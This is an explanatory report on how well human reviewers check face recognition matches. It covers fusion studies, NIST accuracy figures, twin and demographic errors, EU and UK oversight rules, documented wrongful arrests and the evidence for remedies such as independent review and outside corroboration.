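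Studies in other fields fit this pattern. Phillips and colleagues describe research on more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by 140 doctors. A group's combined independent judgments were more accurate than its best doctor's only when the doctors were similarly accurate. The researchers call this the proximal accuracy rule.

In 2025, Phillips and colleagues tested the rule on two existing sets of face ratings. They paired a 2015 network with the 73 examiners, other meeting attendees and students who had judged 84 pairs of faces for up to 30 seconds each. They paired the best 2017 network with the 184 people in the 2018 study.

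Before averaging, the researchers converted each network score, s, to the scale that people had used:

rescaled score = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min) × (h_max − h_min) + h_min

Here s_min and s_max are the network's lowest and highest scores on the test, and h_min and h_max are the lowest and highest human ratings. On the first test, people's ratings ran from 1 (sure the faces were the same person) to 5 (sure they were different people), and the network gave a distance between the two faces. If its distances ran from 10 to 30, a distance of 15 would become a rating of 2. Averaging this with a person's rating of 4 would give 3.

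The researchers defined the benefit of fusion as the AUC of the averaged ratings minus the AUC of the better judge. The benefit shrank as the gap in accuracy between the person and the network grew, with a correlation of −0.90 on the first test and −0.85 on the second. The pattern also held for pairs of people.

Selective fusion averages the person's and the network's ratings if the person's AUC is within a set distance of the network's. Otherwise it uses the network's answer alone. Of the distances the researchers tried, 0.092 worked best on the first test and 0.188 on the second. People with an AUC as low as 0.855 could therefore improve a network that scored 0.947 on the first test, and people with an AUC as low as 0.770 could improve one that scored 0.958 on the second.

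| Who decides | Average AUC, 84 pairs | Average AUC, 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Network fused with everyone | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Selective fusion | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| People paired at random | 0.946 | 0.874 |
| People in the best possible pairs | 0.973 | 0.961 |

On the 84-pair test, fusing the network with each person raised average accuracy, but about a quarter of the combinations were less accurate than the network alone, and the worst had an AUC of 0.874. Selective fusion removed these combinations but raised the average by only another 0.007. On the 20-pair test, the average after fusing the network with each person was lower than the network's own score. The median was still 0.969, so a minority of weak partners caused most of the drop in the average.

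### Weaknesses in the evidence for selective fusion

The researchers chose each cutoff on the same data they used to measure its success, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. A fairer test would fix the cutoff on one group of people and photographs and apply it to another. The best cutoff on one test was twice the best cutoff on the other, so neither is ready for an agency to adopt. The results for the best possible human pairs have the same weakness, because a computer chose those pairs by comparing the fused scores of all possible pairs on the same test.

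The procedure also requires the agency to know each person's accuracy beforehand, and tests measure it imprecisely. By a standard formula, a person's AUC of 0.85 on 84 pairs has a margin of error of about 0.08, almost as large as the 0.092 cutoff. The agency would therefore wrongly include or exclude many people near the cutoff. Weighting each person's judgments by accuracy would avoid a sharp cutoff, but the agency would still need good estimates of that accuracy.

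A network's accuracy also depends on the photographs. The 2015 network in the first test appears to be the one that scored only 0.68 on the 2018 study's 20 pairs, since both papers cite the same source for it. An agency would therefore have to compare people and software on images like those in its own work.

Newer algorithms are also much more accurate, so fewer people can improve their results. Under the formula for unrelated errors, a person would need an AUC of about 0.90 to improve the results of an algorithm with an AUC of 0.999. If their errors overlapped, the person would need a higher AUC.

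Neither test resembles a police search. Half of the pairs in the first test and 60% in the second showed the same person, whereas most candidates on a search list are not the person sought. The algorithm has also already selected those candidates for their high scores, so averaging in the same scores would add little information and could favor the closest lookalike. Neuroscience News' *Face Recognition Experts Perform Better with AI as Partners* points out that the 2018 study did not test combining examiners and algorithms in an operational setting either.

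### Keeping the judgments independent

To keep their judgment independent, reviewers must record a rating before they see the algorithm's verdict, similarity score or ranking. Otherwise the algorithm's answer may sway their rating, and averaging the two would partly count the algorithm twice. The system should also lock the first rating so that reviewers cannot change it after they learn the algorithm's answer.

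When several people review a match, each should judge it without seeing the others' opinions or the case file. The file could push them all toward the same mistake even if they never speak to one another.

Reviewers cannot be fully independent of the algorithm in an ordinary search, because they know it chose the candidates. Hiding the scores and shuffling the list removes some of its influence. A second algorithm could score the candidates separately, but it might confuse the same faces as the first. In the 2018 study, adding the other 2017 network to the combination of an examiner and the best network brought no further gain, but the median was already 1.0, the maximum.

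An agency should also keep the separate ratings, because an average hides disagreement. On a scale from −3 to +3, an average of zero could come from two unsure judges, or from one certain of a match and one certain of a mismatch. In the second case, a closer examination may reveal what one of them missed.

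## What human review adds when the algorithm is more accurate

In police and border systems, a reviewer usually confirms or rejects the algorithm's result, and nobody averages the reviewer's rating with the algorithm's. This made obvious sense when people matched faces better than software did. The best algorithms are now far more accurate than most people at matching good photographs of strangers. A reviewer can still catch some of the algorithm's errors, but may also overturn correct matches.

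### How accurate the best algorithms are

NIST fixes each algorithm's false match rate and then counts the genuine matches it misses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that the leading one-to-one algorithm on police mugshots at the end of March 2026 missed about one genuine match in 500, at a threshold that allowed one false match in a million comparisons. Many less prominent products are also accurate. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes one that missed 1.08% of genuine matches on border photographs at the same false match rate, ranking 112th among more than 350 entries.

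In one-to-many tests in early 2025, the best algorithm searched 1.6 million mugshots and missed the right person about once in 2,000 searches. Its threshold allowed a false match in about one search in 300. Accuracy has improved since then. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its newest algorithm came first in NIST's latest mugshot searches, including one of 12 million people. On border photographs, it made over 40% fewer errors than the company's 2025 entry. The announcement gives no absolute error rates.

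By comparison, the average person gets 10 to 30% of pairs wrong on face matching tests, although researchers make those tests deliberately hard.

Algorithms do much worse outside these conditions. When the best mugshot algorithm searched visa photographs for people photographed at a kiosk, its miss rate rose from about one in 500 to one in 30. Grother lists very poor images, long gaps between photographs, children and injuries as the main remaining causes of error. In tests, a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose gallery photographs were taken ten years earlier, when they were young teenagers. Some other algorithms did much better.

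Grother also tested ten algorithms by using photographs of himself to search for his 2004 portrait among images of 12 million other people. The algorithms ranked the portrait first, with a high score, even when the search photograph was a full profile from 2014. But with one search photograph the portrait ranked outside the top 50, and with another only one algorithm found it, in 15th place.

Poor images can cause false matches as well as misses. Grother shows an image of 32 by 24 pixels that gets a high score against a photograph of someone else. Reviewers offer little protection here, since people perform close to chance on very low-resolution faces.

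### Identical twins

For NIST's report on twins, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022) set each algorithm's threshold to allow one false match in 10,000 comparisons of ordinary mugshots. At those thresholds, five leading algorithms falsely matched more than 99% of identical twins and about 80% of same-sex fraternal twins. A threshold high enough to separate twins would have rejected too many genuine matches to be usable. Algorithms that were more accurate with ordinary faces did no better with twins. Grother still listed twins as an exception in June 2026.

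*Twin identification over viewpoint change* (Parde, Strehle and colleagues, 2022) compared a neural network with 87 students. Each student rated 40 pairs of photographs of the same person, 40 of identical twins and 40 of unrelated people of similar age and the same sex and race. The researchers cropped the photographs to the inner face and varied the viewpoint.

| Viewpoints in the pair | Students' AUC, unrelated people | Students' AUC, twins |
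|---|---|---|
| Both from the front | 0.969 | 0.874 |
| Front and 45 degrees | 0.933 | 0.691 |
| Front and full profile | 0.869 | 0.652 |

The network had an AUC of 1.0 with unrelated people and 0.96 with twins. It equaled or beat every student in all but one condition.

That result is compatible with NIST's because the two tests measure different things. AUC measures how often pairs of the same person score higher than pairs of twins. NIST counted how many pairs of twins scored above a threshold meant to reject strangers. Suppose an algorithm gives a score of 0.90 to every pair of the same person, 0.80 to twins and 0.10 to strangers. Its AUC for twins is a perfect 1.0, but with a threshold of 0.40 it accepts every pair of twins as the same person.

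A reviewer could therefore add a lot when one twin poses as the other. Under the standard signal detection model, the students, whose AUC was 0.874, would catch about 79% of twins and reject about 21% of genuine pairs if they favored neither answer. With one face at 45 degrees, they would miss about 36% of twins and reject about 36% of genuine pairs.

More time also helps. Parde and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with twins in which people judged 93% of pairs correctly when they had longer to look and 79% when they had two seconds. People did better when the twins had facial marks. Hanaoka and colleagues note that many networks shrink or compress photographs, which removes fine skin texture. A facial examiner who opens the original image can use detail that the network never received.

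Grother similarly suggests that people may be better than algorithms at telling twins apart and at ruling out a match because a small feature appears in only one of the photographs. But a busy reviewer is unlikely to look for such a feature without a reason to suspect a twin.

### Differences between ethnic groups

Software is also more likely to confuse strangers from some groups than from others. According to the Federation of American Scientists, ten leading algorithms in NIST's 2025 data had an average false match rate about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans. The chief scientist of a face recognition company told the federation that the gap between racial groups in practice is closer to 1.5 times. NIST's test uses country of birth as a stand-in for race, and cameras and labeling errors may differ between countries.

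Reviewers could narrow or widen this gap. Suppose an algorithm makes 23 times as many false matches in one group as in another, and reviewers catch 70% of them in the first group but 85% in the second. The gap would double, leaving 46 times as many false matches in the first group as in the second. The other-race effect makes this possible, but its size varies. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, reviewers did slightly better on lists for applicants who were not white.

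Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020), in *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, found that six commercial networks outperformed typical people on standard tests. But the networks also matched pairs in which the researchers had altered one photograph to make the person appear to be of a different sex or race, and the best networks did this most often. A reviewer would easily notice such a mismatch, though searches rarely involve photographs altered in this way. Ordinary pairs that were difficult for people tended to be difficult for the networks too.

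### How many false matches untrained people catch

Edakoth and colleagues measured directly how well people catch the errors of current commercial software. They ran four algorithms on good photographs of 2,087 people, removed twins, and found the pairs of strangers that each algorithm would accept at different thresholds. They sorted these false matches into three bands by score. The loosest band contained pairs that passed the threshold for a false match rate of one in 1,000 but failed the threshold for one in 10,000. The strictest contained pairs that passed the threshold for one in 100,000 but failed the threshold for one in a million.

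Each of the 801 untrained reviewers judged 12 pairs from one algorithm: three false matches from each band and three genuine matches. They had no time limit, and the researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

The reviewers wrongly accepted about 8.5% of false matches in the laxest band and 21% in the strictest, so their error rate more than doubled. The paper states in one sentence that detection fell by more than half, but it fell from about 91% to 79%.

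Results also varied by algorithm. The percentages below come from the paper's figures for sensitivity and criterion.

| Algorithm | False matches accepted, laxest band | Middle band | Strictest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| B | 7% | 11% | 24% |
| C | 11% | 11% | 29% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 17% |

Edakoth and colleagues suggest that agencies choosing an algorithm should consider how well people can spot its errors. This is sensible, but the study is weak evidence for ranking products. Each figure depends on only three pairs of faces, so one very close lookalike could explain much of the difference between algorithms A and C.

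Reviewers accepted only 67% of the genuine matches. This figure is based on just six different genuine pairs of photographs across the four versions of the test, which shared some pairs.

### What a stricter threshold and a reviewer achieve together

A stricter threshold makes each remaining false match harder to spot but leaves far fewer of them. The table shows what would happen in ten million comparisons of different people if reviewers performed as they did in the experiment.

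| False match rates at the edges of the band | False matches in the band | Wrongly accepted by reviewers | Left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 9,000 | 8.5% | 765 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 900 | 10.4% | 94 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 90 | 21% | 19 |

(The 10.4% comes from the paper's sensitivity of 1.70 and criterion of 0.41 for the middle band.)

A threshold of one in 1,000 lets through all three bands, so about 878 false matches would remain after review. That number would fall to 113 at a threshold of one in 10,000 and to 19 at one in 100,000. These totals exclude the ten or so false matches that score above the strictest threshold, which the experiment did not include.

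Without a reviewer, the threshold of one in 100,000 would let through about 100 false matches, far fewer than the 878 that remain when people check the results of the laxest threshold. An agency that wants fewer false matches should therefore tighten the threshold first, if its photographs are good enough. None of the four algorithms missed more than 1% of genuine matches at any of these thresholds.

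Adding a reviewer at the strict threshold would remove most of the remaining false matches, but the reviewer could also reject many genuine ones. If reviewers rejected 33% of genuine matches, as in the experiment, they would wrongly reject about 3,300 of 10,000 genuine travelers. The real number should be lower, because Edakoth and colleagues chose the genuine pairs with the lowest scores that still passed the strictest threshold. In the Sydney live test, passport officers wrongly rejected only 6% of valid photographs.

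The researchers also used the highest-scoring false matches in each band. Typical false matches should be easier to spot, so the calculation probably overstates how many would remain with photographs like these. Other features of the experiment made the task easier than real work. Photographs in real cases are often worse, larger galleries contain closer lookalikes, and working reviewers may see a "match" verdict that sways them.

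### The case that review catches different errors

Edakoth and colleagues argue that their results support human review, because even untrained people caught about 79% of the hardest false matches. People who judged likeness exactly as the algorithms did would have had to reject at least as many genuine matches to do this. False matches near the top of the strictest band scored almost as high as the lowest-scoring genuine matches, yet people accepted 21% of false matches in that band and 67% of genuine ones. People must therefore have seen differences that the algorithms underweighted or missed.

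Human judgments of which faces look alike also overlap to some extent with algorithms' scores. Reviewers missed a larger share of false matches when the software had scored the pair as more alike. Parde and colleagues found a similar overlap between the students' average ratings and the network's scores, which were reliably related in six of nine types of pair, with correlations from 0.38 to 0.63.

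Review can remove many false matches even though it is not an independent check. The experiment did not include trained examiners, who would probably do better than these volunteers because they wrongly match photos of different people less often on other tests.

### The case that people make a better machine worse

The Federation of American Scientists warns that agencies cannot count on people to correct an algorithm's errors. Algorithms tend to fail on cases that are hard for people too, and adding a less accurate person's judgment can reduce accuracy.

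Research on other tasks supports this concern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives the figures from that analysis:

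| Stronger partner alone | Combination compared with the stronger partner |
|---|---|
| Person | 0.46 standard deviations better |
| AI | 0.54 standard deviations worse |

The combination still beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. An agency that only compares its reviewers' performance before and after they got the software could therefore see a large improvement without noticing that the software alone would have done better.

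*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found losses mainly in decision tasks, while people and AI gained from working together to create content. Reviewing a match is a decision task. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an updated analysis in which AI agents find studies and extract their results, reports a larger average loss of 0.35 standard deviations. This is evidence against the problem fading, which the studies from 2022 and 2023 might have suggested because they showed no overall loss or gain.

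People who saw an accurate algorithm's answers matched faces better than before, but worse than the algorithm did alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a similar problem in radiology, where doctors gave the AI's predictions too little weight and did not improve on average.

Despite these averages, a person may still help a more accurate machine. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) shows mathematically that the benefit depends on how their errors are related as well as on how accurate each is. In its tests on forecasting questions, current AI models did not meet the conditions for a benefit. With faces, selective fusion improved results only when the person's accuracy was close enough to the network's.

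### How the reviewer's role changes the answer

Most of these studies measure overall performance, which can hide a trade-off between false matches and missed genuine matches. If reviewers can only reject the algorithm's matches, the only new errors they can introduce are rejections of genuine matches. They may lower overall accuracy and still make the system safer for people it wrongly matches.

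At an e-gate, by contrast, the officer sees only travelers the gate has rejected, and may admit an impostor among them. If officers accepted impostors at the 14% rate found in the Sydney live test, about one in seven of the impostors the gate caught would get through. Review here makes the border more convenient for honest travelers but slightly less secure.

When police search without a threshold, the algorithm makes no decision for the reviewer to overturn. Each wrong candidate the reviewer rejects is one fewer false lead.

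### How costly each error must be

For a reviewer who can only reject matches, the benefit also depends on how many of the matches are false and how much harm each error does. Review reduces total harm when:

harm of a false match / harm of a rejected genuine match > (genuine matches / false matches) × (share of genuine matches rejected / share of false matches caught)

In the table, reviewers are assumed to catch 79% of false matches. In one column they reject 33% of genuine matches, as Edakoth's reviewers did, and in the other they reject 6%, as the Sydney officers did.

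| Share of the algorithm's matches that are false | Harm ratio needed if reviewers reject 33% of genuine matches | If they reject 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 417 | 76 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

When nearly all matches are genuine, as at a border, having a person check every one is worthwhile only if missing an impostor does far more harm than delaying an honest traveler. That may be true if a wrongly rejected traveler only spends a few minutes at a second desk, but it is much less likely if the traveler misses a flight.

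People on a watchlist rarely walk past the camera, so a large share of alerts may be false. If so, human review is worthwhile even if wrongly rejecting a genuine match does several times as much harm as stopping the wrong person. The case for review is stronger still when a false match could lead to an arrest.

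## Human review as a legal and police safeguard

Rules on face recognition usually specify who must check a match and what police may do with it afterward. The rules described here set no minimum accuracy for the reviewer, so how well they protect people depends on how accurate reviewers are and whether later steps in the investigation catch their mistakes.

### What the rules require

Many police forces treat a match only as an investigative lead. Officers may use it to decide whom to investigate, but they need other evidence before arresting anyone. Under this policy, a reviewer can be wrong quite often without harming many people, as long as investigators look for evidence that could prove the match wrong.

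Some agencies also have a second person check the match. The British government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* describes a check by a trained operator and then by the investigating officer. The officer knows the case and knows that a colleague has already approved the match, so the second check is not independent.

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bars organizations from acting on a remote biometric identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. For searches of recorded images, Article 26(10) also bars police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on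 the system's output.

The two-person rule has large exceptions. It does not cover one-to-one checks such as e-gates. EU or national law can also exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities, the main users of face searches, where lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate. An explanatory passage in the Act allows the person operating the system to be one of the two reviewers. The article does not require the reviewers to work without seeing the similarity score or each other's answers.

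The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these requirements. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for this class of system. On that timetable, the two-person rule does not yet apply.

How much a second reviewer helps depends on how independently the two people judge. Suppose a tenth of candidate lists include the right person. The first reviewer picks the right person from 70% of those lists and wrongly picks someone from 10% of the others. Police act only if the second reviewer confirms the choice.

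| Second reviewer | True matches confirmed | Lists without the right person that lead to a false match | Confirmed matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or one who always agrees | 70% | 10% | 44% |
| Repeats 80% of the right picks and half of the wrong ones | 56% | 5% | 55% |
| Has the same error rates, with unrelated errors | 49% | 1% | 84% |

An agency that complies with a two-person rule could be in any of these rows. Requiring both people to agree also loses some true matches.

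### What people checked in known wrongful arrests

In the Detroit search that led to Robert Williams's arrest, the image analyst selected the ninth of 243 candidates, so a warning against simply accepting the software's top result would not have prevented the mistake. A rule against searching with poor images might have prevented it, since the probe image had already received a quality rating of "poor". After the search, police put Williams's outdated license photograph in a lineup, and a witness picked it.

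Detroit police also arrested Porcha Woodruff after a face search and a lineup. According to Argueta and colleagues, the search returned an old booking photograph of her. The victim then picked her from a lineup that used an older driver's license photograph, although a newer one existed. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description of the culprit had not mentioned a pregnancy. Her current appearance therefore gave a reason to doubt the match that no one could have found by comparing old photographs.

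In 2023, Florida police arrested a man named Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, the face match was the key evidence police used against his alibi. They later cleared him, and in June 2026 he joined a lawsuit against the police department and others. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, attributes the Jacksonville arrests to police treating candidate matches as probable cause, the American legal standard for an arrest, when they should have investigated them as leads.

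Under a lead-only policy, police should check a match against the suspect's alibi. In Dillon's case they dismissed his alibi because of the match. Something similar seems to have happened in Britain, where Thames Valley Police arrested a man named Choudhury over a burglary 100 miles away. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day, but officers took him into custody anyway. Police had his photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021.

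In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, refused to dismiss a lawsuit over a similar failure, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on Reuters. Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. His complaint states that the department's policy allowed face recognition only as a source of leads. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

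The court decided only that the case against the detective, Ryan Kilmer, could go ahead and that he was not immune from it at this stage. It did not find that he did anything wrong, and he denies that he did. The ruling also bears on another human check, the judge who approves a warrant. Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that no one would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A judge who doesn't know that a case rests on a face match cannot question the match. New Jersey lawmakers are considering a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

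These cases do not show how often review fails. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, including that of Christopher Gatlin, who was jailed for 17 months. CBS News put the number at over a dozen that June. Such counts probably miss people who never learned that police had used face recognition, and they leave out false matches that reviewers or detectives caught. The cases are more useful for showing how errors get past review. In those of Dillon, Choudhury and Osorio, evidence of where each man had been could have exposed the error before the arrest.

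### What British inspectors found

In a November 2026 report, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, examined searches on recorded images. British police ran 291,341 such searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). CaraComp sells face comparison software, but it attributes the figures to the inspectors.

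Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes coverage by the Guardian, gives more of the findings. Some investigators did not know that a result was intelligence rather than evidence, or that they had to make further inquiries before acting on it. Some did not look for enough supporting evidence. In a few cases, officers relied on results so heavily that they took inappropriate action. Users also submitted blurred images and images with several faces. CaraComp adds that police did not always record their searches, which makes it hard to find out later why someone became a suspect.

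The first finding is the most serious, because a lead-only policy cannot work if investigators do not know about it. It is also the easiest to fix, since investigators need to learn a rule rather than get better at comparing faces. The coverage does not include the number of investigators who misunderstood the results or the error rate of the people who reviewed the candidates.

The 74% figure counts searches in which the software returned a face, so it also does not show how many found the right person. Scottish figures suggest that few searches produce anything useful. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches or leads from 4,006 searches, or 2%, though the 4,006 include searches of a database of child abuse images. If most lists contain nobody relevant, British reviewers spend much of their time rejecting people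 who are not the person sought.

At this scale, even good reviewers would produce many false leads. About 216,000 of the British searches returned a face. If half of those lists lacked the right person, and reviewers wrongly picked someone from 10% of that half, they would produce almost 11,000 false leads a year. Both rates are only illustrative, but under a lead-only policy, investigators would have to rule out all of these false leads.

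Nobody knows how many of these leads end in a wrongful arrest. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national police database, according to National Police Chiefs' Council documents cited by Liberty Investigates. The outlet noted that the number of people police had questioned after a false match was also unknown.

The inspectors found no comprehensive law governing the technology. A week earlier, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) had announced plans for such a law and for an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. That body could require forces to measure and publish their reviewers' error rates, which would fill the largest gap in the evidence.

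### Why a photo lineup may repeat the same mistake

Police often follow a face search with a photo lineup, in which a witness views photos of the suspect and several people known to be innocent, called fillers. A lineup is a good test only if police suspect the person for some reason other than their face. If the face search is the only reason, the lineup is not an independent check, even though the witness saw the culprit and has no connection to the software.

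A witness's choice of a suspect from a lineup is weaker evidence if police found him through a face search than if they found him through fingerprints. A suspect found through a face search is in the lineup because he looks like the culprit, so the witness may pick him for the same reason that the algorithm and the reviewer did. An innocent man found through fingerprints probably looks no more like the culprit than anyone else, so the witness has less reason to pick him.

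The July 2026 study by Argueta and colleagues measured this risk with 104 participants. Most of its lineups replaced the culprit with the closest lookalike the algorithm found in a gallery. When the culprit was in the lineup, participants picked him 54.9% of the time.

| Gallery searched | Picked the lookalike | Lookalike's share of all picks | Picks of the real man, when present, per pick of the lookalike |
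|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.2% | 20% | 6.7 |
| 5,000 | 8.7% | 20% | 6.3 |
| 24,000 | 20.2% | 32% | 2.7 |

(The last two columns are calculated from the study's results.)

In a fair lineup of six, an innocent suspect should receive about 17% of mistaken picks. The lookalikes from the two smaller galleries received slightly more than that, but those from the largest gallery received almost twice as many. The researchers had chosen the fillers from the 21st to 25th most similar faces in the 5,000-image gallery, so the fillers looked less like the culprit than a lookalike from the largest gallery did.

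The last column is a likelihood ratio, and it shows how much a witness's pick should increase suspicion:

odds after the lineup = odds before the lineup × likelihood ratio

If there is a 44% chance that the reviewer selected the right person, as in the first row of the earlier table, the odds are 0.78 to 1. A witness's pick would raise the probability to 84% with a ratio of 6.7, but only to 68% with a ratio of 2.7. In the second case, about one in three people picked by both the reviewer and the witness would be innocent. If the lookalike resembled the culprit so closely that witnesses picked both equally often, a witness's pick would leave the probability at 44%.

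The study had only eight target men, so the exact ratios are uncertain. The lineups from the largest gallery also involved two men who did not appear in the lineups that included the real target. Participants had just spent one to five minutes sorting photographs of the target, whereas a real witness may have glimpsed the culprit weeks earlier. In an actual search, a reviewer would choose the suspect from the candidate list. Argueta and colleagues doubt that this would remove the problem. Review could make the problem worse, because a face that has convinced one person is likely to convince another.

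The researchers also conclude that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. When the real man was not in the lineup, people who picked someone rated their confidence on a ten-point scale at an average of 5.8 with the smallest gallery, 5.4 with the middle one and 6.2 with the largest. The largest gallery differed reliably only from the middle one, and the averages include people who picked fillers. Average confidence was higher, at 7.5, when the real man was present, so confidence was still somewhat informative.

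Police could choose fillers who look more like the culprit, which would make an innocent suspect stand out less. But the study cites research by Bergold and Heaton in which witnesses picked fillers more often when the fillers looked too much like the suspect. A better solution is to require other evidence before the lineup. American Psychological Association guidelines recommend that police have evidence-based grounds for suspecting someone before putting them in a lineup. Under an Indiana law that took effect in 2026, police who used face recognition to identify a suspect may not hold a lineup without other evidence that the suspect committed the crime.

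The same reasoning applies to other apparent corroboration. An officer who compares the two photographs again, or a shop employee who recognizes the suspect from the video still, can be misled by the same likeness. A witness's description of the culprit's sex, age and ethnicity also adds little, even if the suspect fits it, because people who look alike usually share these traits.

### The argument that oversight rules legitimize flawed systems

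Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules of this kind can do harm. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and made two main objections. First, research suggests that people can't provide the oversight these policies assume, since they often miss an algorithm's errors and overrule it when it is right. Second, the promise of human oversight makes a flawed system seem acceptable, which lets agencies and vendors adopt it without fixing it and shifts the blame for its errors to the person overseeing it.

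Research on face matching partly supports the first objection. Ordinary passport staff did no better than untrained people on candidate lists, and people in experiments fail to correct many wrong verdicts. But specially trained examiners do much better, and even untrained people caught most of the false matches that commercial software made with good photographs. People can therefore do the job in at least some conditions, but Green's argument shows that most agencies do not know whether their own reviewers can.

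Britain's experience illustrates the second objection. After tests showed that the national search system produced more false matches for some groups, the government wrote in its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* that police were confident that their training and procedures protected the public from this bias. The inspectors later found that some investigators did not follow those procedures or know about them. The government had asked for that inspection, as it announced in the same document, so it did not rely on the assurance alone.

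The main argument for keeping human reviewers is that removing them would make the process worse. A search with no similarity threshold returns candidates even when the person is not in the database, so without a reviewer to reject them, every such search would produce a false lead. People who are wrongly accused can also hold a named decision-maker responsible. Osorio could sue a detective and ask a court to examine what that detective did and disclosed, which would be harder to do with software.

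This reply argues against letting algorithms decide alone, which Green does not propose. The paper would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review that case before the agency adopted the system. Most current rules let an agency assume that its reviewers are effective until something goes wrong, so the disagreement is over whether the agency must prove this first. A test with known answers can measure reviewers' accuracy at little cost, so it is reasonable to expect that evidence from an agency whose matches can lead to arrests.

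Holding one detective accountable through a lawsuit may bring compensation, but it does not correct a badly set threshold or a lack of training. The agency controls both, so Dillon's lawsuit also names the police department.

### Evidence for each remedy

The studies supporting the remedies below used test images with known answers. None measured whether the remedy reduced false leads or wrongful arrests in real investigations.

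Requiring outside evidence before an arrest has the strongest case, although nobody has tested it in an experiment. Unlike the other remedies, it does not depend on anyone's ability to compare faces. The evidence must be something an innocent lookalike would be unlikely to match, such as fingerprints, phone location or a purchase record. Location is especially useful after a search of a national database, because most lookalikes in it live far from the crime. Some investigations will find no such evidence, and a strict rule would then let some guilty people go free. The Florence case suggests that a written policy is not enough, so forces could require officers to list the other evidence in every warrant application and disclose the face recognition search.

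Clear arithmetic and software tests support the use of score cut-offs, but cut-offs exclude true matches when the probe image is poor. British police forces raised their threshold for a month in 2024, which was close to a field trial, but no one has published a check of how many of the excluded candidates were the right person.

Good evidence also supports testing and selecting reviewers, because the best reviewers make far fewer errors than average and the differences between people are fairly stable. An agency should test people twice, on lists like those they will review. No study has compared selected and ordinary reviewers on the same real cases.

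Using two independent reviewers should also reduce errors, because averaging people's separate judgments improved accuracy in many experiments. Most of those experiments used single pairs of photographs, and averaging sometimes reduced false matches only slightly.

The evidence for having reviewers judge the faces before they see scores or case details is less direct. Labels and criminal records shift people's answers in experiments, but the participants were members of the public, and nobody has shown that hiding this information makes working reviewers more accurate. Case details are irrelevant to comparing two faces, so hiding them has almost no downside. Hiding an accurate algorithm's verdict could reduce accuracy, unless a fixed rule later combines it with the reviewer's rating.

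Seeded tests are cases with known answers that an agency slips into the normal workload. Nobody knows whether they make face reviewers more accurate. They are more useful for measuring errors, and they would let agencies test the other remedies at work. A force could randomly assign searches to its current procedure or a new one, and add to both some lists that it knows do not contain the right person. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong picks from 20% to 10%, it would need about 200 such lists under each procedure, or somewhat more because one reviewer's answers tend to be similar. Those 400 lists would equal about 0.14% of the searches that British police ran in a year.
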